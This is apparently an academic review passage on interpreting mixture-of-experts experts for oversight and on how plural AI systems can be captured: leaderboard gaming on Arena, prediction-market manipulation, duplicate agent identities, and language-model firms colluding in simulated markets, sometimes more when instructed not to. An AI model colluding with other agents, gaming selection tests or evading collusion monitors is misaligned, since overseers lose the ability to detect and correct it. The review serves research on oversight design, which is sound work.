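Herbst and colleagues proposed interpreting whole experts, since a model has far fewer experts than neurons. For each expert, they collected 20 passages in which it changed the model's internal state the most. A language model read these passages, along with the words the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model then used the label to sort 20 new passages, half from that expert and half from others in the same layer. Most labels scored above 0.8.

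The labels mostly describe narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in mathematical typesetting, another completes chemical names, and a third fills in rules from role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in small tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

They also tested whether an expert's label predicts its effect. For 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote sentences in which the label implied that the expert should promote a certain word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert usually ranked among the top eight in its layer by its contribution to that word. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token, so this ranking shows little more than that the router chose the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, which is weak evidence of selectivity because random routing would leave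 it out 87.5% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the router consistently chose the expert on the sentences written for it.

Some labels were wrong. One expert was labelled "predict the second half of common abbreviations" because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but it also completed words such as "jungle", file paths and web addresses. The label had perfect precision but a recall of only 0.3 (F1 0.46), so an overseer who trusted it would have missed most of what the expert does.

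### One expert with several unrelated jobs

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that such mixtures are typical. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 topics.

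All 20 features of an expert with a single subject would fall in one topic, while random features would cover about 16.6 topics. Experts averaged 11.3 topics in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so they are more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. One expert handled both programming directives and "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated subjects can share an expert, as they can share a neuron, because they rarely appear together. Load balancing may add to the effect by spreading the tokens of one subject across many experts.

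They also retested labels made by Herbst and colleagues' method, which scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.49 and 0.60 for labels built from features. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.8. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the earlier test, where half the passages were positive, but 0.26 on the new one, where 15% were. The earlier test also used passages in which the expert had its strongest effects, while the new one sampled its ordinary work, which a label can describe poorly even if it describes the strongest effects well.

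### Geometry and subject matter

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain routing without referring to subjects at all. At each layer, a model represents a token by a list of numbers called its hidden state, $h$. The router multiplies this list by a table of weights, $P$, to score the experts. For any two tokens,

$$\|Ph_i-Ph_j\|\le\|P\|\,\|h_i-h_j\|$$

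The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores, and $\|P\|$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch any distance. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state therefore get nearly the same scores. The reverse does not hold, since tokens with very different hidden states can also go to the same expert. Wang and colleagues proved a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in five models.

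Wang and colleagues then showed that routing can match human expectations poorly. They ran solutions to 30 competition maths problems, written by 60 different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by two different writing models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as solutions to different problems by one writing model, so which model wrote the text mattered about as much as which problem it solved. However, all the problems were mathematical, so the test provides little evidence on whether maths and law use different experts. In another test, they found that hidden states were less similar between maths passages and general web passages than between passages from the same collection, which would lead the router to treat maths and web text differently.

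In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated the same experts while the model was reading, and different ones only once it began to answer. An overseer who checks which experts a prompt activates may therefore learn little about which ones will shape the answer.

### How the findings fit together

Geometry and meaning are compatible explanations, because a token's hidden state carries information about its meaning. The probe results are also consistent with mixed experts, since each Qwen3-30B-A3B expert has 768 neurons per layer and could contain one neuron that responds only to herbs and another that responds only to programming directives.

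Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found evidence in six models that neurons specialise by subject, but that the boundaries of this specialisation do not match those between experts. They picked the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, such as medicine, maths or code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Some experts held more than their share of the neurons used for only one kind of text, and the router tended to send them more of that text, but these experts also held neurons for other subjects.

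The sequence of experts that a model selects across layers may also be more informative than its selection at any one layer. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, grouped tokens that had the same top expert at each of nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b. With 32 experts per layer, about 35 trillion such paths are possible, enough for very fine distinctions. Tokens on the same path tended to have related meanings, even in different languages. In another model, colons that introduced lists followed different paths from colons that separated hours from minutes.

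### From an expert's role to the model's behaviour

An overseer cannot tell what a model will do just from knowing what an expert or path responds to. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested this by forcing Qwen3-30B-A3B to use chosen paths. Routing a colon in computer code through the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the output from 9% to 79%. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was only 0.8%, and the text hardly changed.

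The difference seems to come from feedback. Once the model has written a digit, another digit becomes more likely. Forcing the path for only the first four tokens raised the share of digits to 60%. Topics may lack this feedback.

Removing an expert can also have little effect. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts at individual tokens in three models. They tested four common measures of an expert's importance, including how often the router uses it, and none reliably predicted which removals would do the most harm. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts reduced the probability of the correct next token by at most about 8% on average, compared with about 35% in the last layer. The router's weights are therefore a poor estimate of influence weights, and a correct label for an expert may describe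 work that other parts of the model can also do.

### Finding and removing unwanted behaviour

Inspection has helped researchers change behaviour they had already identified. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) switched off experts it had linked to particular facts. This worked better than switching off random experts, but GLM-4.5-Air lost the fact in every language for only 69 of 381 questions.

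The closest evidence on safety comes from *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). Liang, Wang and colleagues identified experts involved in failures to refuse harmful requests and retrained them. Their tests confirmed that the safety improvement came from those experts. When they instead retrained the whole model, the gains collapsed once they restored the original routing, which suggests that the router had learned to avoid the faulty experts. The gains from retraining only the chosen experts survived the same test. These results show that inspecting individual experts can help repair a known fault.

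Giving experts separate roles may be easier than discovering roles that training has mixed together. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added new experts to already trained models to hold hazardous knowledge. They then trained the models further, updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the original experts on ordinary text. The original experts gradually lost their hazardous knowledge. The researchers then deleted the new experts, which in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3.

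The removal also lasted. After a light cleanup of the remaining experts, the model scored 32.4% on the hazardous questions, and further training on ordinary text raised the score only to 42.8%. With the best alternative method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

Liang and colleagues needed examples of the failures, and Jin and colleagues needed a collection of hazardous text. An overseer looking for a hidden goal may have neither, and would then have to notice something suspicious among thousands of labels, since Qwen3-30B-A3B alone has 6,144 experts. None of these experiments tested whether anyone could do that. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative, checking them by removing experts, and never relying on interpretation alone as a guarantee of safety.

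## Field experiments and simulations of capture

A party can capture a system without corrupting any of its components, so the best evidence on capture comes from studies of rankings, betting markets and simulated firms.

### What a party has to control

The table lists the main routes to capture, using the example of a town that bases its flood warnings on rain models. In the plural designs, the town has nine models.

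| Design | What the party must control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One selected model | The winning model | The party bribes the engineer who maintains it |
| One selected model | The test that picks the winner | The party finds out which days the test uses and tunes its model to them |
| Several models | The aggregator or router | The party edits the table of weights |
| Several models | A large share of the wealth or votes | A rich trader bets heavily against rain |
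| Several models | Many apparent identities | One company enters five copies of its model under different names |
| Several models | A supplier common to all members | The party alters the base model from which all nine owners built theirs |
| Several models | An agreement among members | Five owners agree to forecast dry weather |

Creating extra identities is an easy way to capture a system that gives each identity one vote. Suppose nine agents vote, and five of them are copies of one agent. The effective number of voters is nine if each agent counts separately, and about 2.8 if the five copies count as one voter with five votes. Both figures are misleading because the copies win every vote, which gives their owner an influence weight of 1.

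Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that developers can copy, slightly modify or restart an agent at almost no cost. If nobody checks who owns each voter, a party facing nine honest agents can outvote them with ten copies.

If votes are weighted by wealth, a trader that splits its money among ten accounts has no more effect on the price than it would with one. But this weighting gives more influence to whoever has more money, and accurate betting already tends to concentrate wealth.

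### Gaming the test that picks the winner

Arena, previously known as Chatbot Arena, is a public ranking of language models that has great influence on the press and the AI industry. Visitors enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with a formula in which a model with score $s_A$ beats one with score $s_B$ with probability

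$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only one version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

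Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests that the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 22 points too high on average.

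Arena correctly noted in a published reply that the two copies' scores were within their margins of error, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this kind of error.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions' scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

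New votes remove the effect of luck, but developers still gain an advantage by choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters. Arena considers helping developers find their best model useful. This is reasonable if the voters want what other users want, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena.

Singh and colleagues found some evidence of this. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, and that the result therefore does not show an equal gain on the live ranking.

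The operator of a ranking can also influence the result. According to Singh and colleagues, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired. They also suspected that only a few companies knew they could test many versions. Arena replied that any developer could do so if there was capacity.

Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would also label the released model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score, but Arena's plans did not include this. The blogger Simon Willison had already criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the selective publication of scores.

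Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and Arena has since begun selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that these sales have reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Arena therefore depends financially on companies it ranks, although this does not show that payment buys a higher rank.

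None of this gave one company lasting control of the ranking, so it falls short of capture. But it shows that a developer can influence a selection test without changing its rivals' models or the ranking's software.

### Pushing the price in a prediction market

In a market, anyone with money can try to change its output by trading. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. Users could not convert its currency back into dollars, but they could convert it into donations to charity.

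The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bet on "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bet on "no" until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. The table shows the gap between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups.

| Time after the bets | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 7 days | 7.5 |
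| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Other traders reversed about a quarter of the change in the first week, but more than half of it remained after two months.

The bets were cheap because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market in which a 5-point change would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, worth $2 in donations. A program on Manifold sets each price from its stocks of $y$ "yes" shares and $n$ "no" shares. In the common case, the price of "yes" is $n/(n+y)$, and each trade leaves the product $yn$ unchanged.

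Suppose the program holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 0.5. Raising it to 0.55 takes about 106 units, which buy 201 "yes" shares that each pay one unit if the event happens. If the true chance is 50%, the shares pay 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator's expected loss is only about 5 units.

Some markets were harder to move than others. The table shows how much of the change other traders reversed within a week.

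| Feature of the market | Markets with the feature | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| An above-median number of traders | 33% | 17% |

Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers did not assign these features at random, so something else about the markets might explain the differences.

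Rasooly and Rozzi explain the pattern with a model in which traders move their own beliefs partway towards the price. Traders bet against an artificial change if they ignore the price when forming their beliefs, but do nothing to reverse it if they adopt the price completely. A forecast on another site gives traders a reason to trust the price less. Relying on the consensus could improve accuracy in Dindo and Massari's markets, but in this model it also makes a manipulated price last longer.

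Earlier research was more reassuring. In a 1998 racetrack experiment, Colin Camerer found that the effect of his bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. However, he cancelled them after about 12 minutes, and racetrack bettors may agree more closely on what the odds should be.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated their test in 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the groups shrank but remained on each of the six days for which they recorded every market.

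The markets in the main experiment had only 27 traders on average when the researchers bet, so the results may not apply to the largest election markets. Those markets should be harder to move because they have more traders, but Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a price change of a given size might last longer there, because reversing it would cost more. They also bet only once in each market, whereas a determined manipulator could keep betting.

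### A trader with much of the money

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a trader, often called a whale. The market had 100 well-informed traders and one whale that always valued a contract at 0.6, about 0.1 above its true value. To cause a meaningful error, the whale needed about 40% of all the money, or about 67 times the average budget of the other traders.

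Smart and colleagues also derived a formula for the error once the price has settled. If the whale has a share $\rho$ of the money and overvalues the contract by $\Delta$, the price is too high by

$$\rho\Delta$$

With 40% of the money and an overvaluation of 0.1, the price is 4 percentage points too high.

The error grows if the other traders partly follow the price. If they give the price a weight of $h$ and the truth a weight of $1-h$, the model's equations imply an error of

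$$\frac{\rho\Delta}{1-(1-\rho)h}$$

If the whale has 30% of the money and overvalues the contract by 20 points, the market price is off by 6 points when the other traders ignore it, about 9 points when they give it half the weight in their estimates, and about 16 points when they give it 90%. In the simulation, moderate price-following hardly slowed the market's recovery from a disturbance. When traders followed the price completely, the market swung back and forth and recovered more slowly.

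The whale loses money to better-informed traders, so its influence should decline unless it can bring in more money. A company or government with other income could keep covering its losses for as long as the false price was useful to it.

The two studies measured different things, so the 40% threshold does not necessarily conflict with price changes that cost $2 and lasted for weeks. Rasooly and Rozzi could detect small average effects because they had hundreds of markets. The simulated traders also received fresh and fairly accurate information at every step, which many real traders lack.

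One remedy is to limit how much each trader can bet. PredictIt, an election market, capped each trader at $3,500 per contract, whereas its competitor Kalshi announced in 2024 that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. A cap has little effect if one person can open many accounts. Smart and colleagues recommend considering such limits where they are enforceable.

### Agreements among members

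Members of a plural system can also capture it together. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms. In each round, both firms chose how much of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms could not message each other, but they saw past quantities, prices and profits.

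An example shows why such firms might collude. Suppose each unit costs 40 to make, and the price of each good is 100 minus half its total output. If the firms compete in both goods, each makes 40 units of each good, the price is 60, and each firm earns 1,600. If each firm instead leaves one good to the other, even without communicating, it makes 60 units of its own good, the price rises to 70, and each firm earns 1,800.

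The researchers rated collusion by how much each firm specialised in one good and how concentrated production was, compared with independent competition. They measured concentration as the sum of squared market shares, which equals one divided by the effective number of firms. They ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
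|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Instructions forbidding collusion | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalties enforced by a separate program | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The instructions made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini models colluded more with them than without. The enforcement program monitored the firms' output and penalized signs of collusion. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and suspended firms from the market 12 times.

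Penalties deter collusion if the chance of detection times the penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the example, each firm gains 200 per round by dividing the market. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must be at least 400.

Using models from different companies did not reliably reduce collusion. Without rules, the average collusion rating on a scale from 0 to 4 was 3.2 for mixed pairs and 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion, so the benefit of variety may depend on the market.

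Enforcement may have worked less well than the figures suggest, because the program looked for some of the same signs that the researchers used to rate collusion. The firms may have learned to avoid those signs while coordinating in other ways. Their total profit fell by 16%, but the fines could account for some of that. The enforcement program also creates a new opportunity for capture, since anyone who controls its rules could exempt a favoured firm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues address this by publishing the rules and recording every penalty in a log that allows additions but no changes.

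Idowu and colleagues surveyed how human institutions fight collusion and how designers might adapt those methods to AI agents. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. One member, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it revealed the cartel. A system of AI agents could likewise spare the first agent to report a collusive agreement. However, agents might file false reports against rivals, and a developer could replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record.

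Other methods make agreements harder to maintain. Sealed bids let a cartel member break an agreement without its partners noticing immediately. New entrants can also disrupt a cartel. Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012. For AI systems, Idowu and colleagues suggest regularly introducing new agents, replacing the agents that act as overseers, and keeping the people who train agents away from the settings that trigger penalties.

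These methods all require a way to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Agents with similar training may act alike without any agreement, which makes it hard to decide which to penalise. Monitors can also miss covert coordination entirely.

### What plurality adds to the cost of capture

An attacker can choose the cheapest route, so adding models raises the cost of capture only if no cheaper route remains. The table uses invented costs in thousands of dollars. Corrupting one model costs $10,000, and systems with several models decide by majority vote.

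| System | Cheapest route | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One selected model, with a secure test | Corrupt the model | 10 |
| One selected model, with a test that is easy to game | Game the test | 5 |
| Nine independent models, with a secure aggregator | Corrupt five models | 50 |
| Nine independent models, with a weak aggregator | Corrupt the aggregator | 8 |
| Nine independent models, with no identity checks | Enter ten copies | 5 |
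| Nine models built on one base model | Corrupt the base model | 20 |

Nine models are five times as expensive to capture as a single model, but only if the aggregator is secure, the system checks identities, and the models have separate owners and separate training. If one company owns all nine, it can change them all at once, even if it trained each one separately. If nine companies own them but built them from the same base model, the supplier of that base model has similar power. Even with separate owners and training, five owners who would profit from the same false forecast may produce it without being bribed.

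Adding two more independent models raises the cost of corrupting a majority from 50 to 60. It does not protect a weak aggregator or a shared base model. An attacker who can enter copies needs only two more copies.
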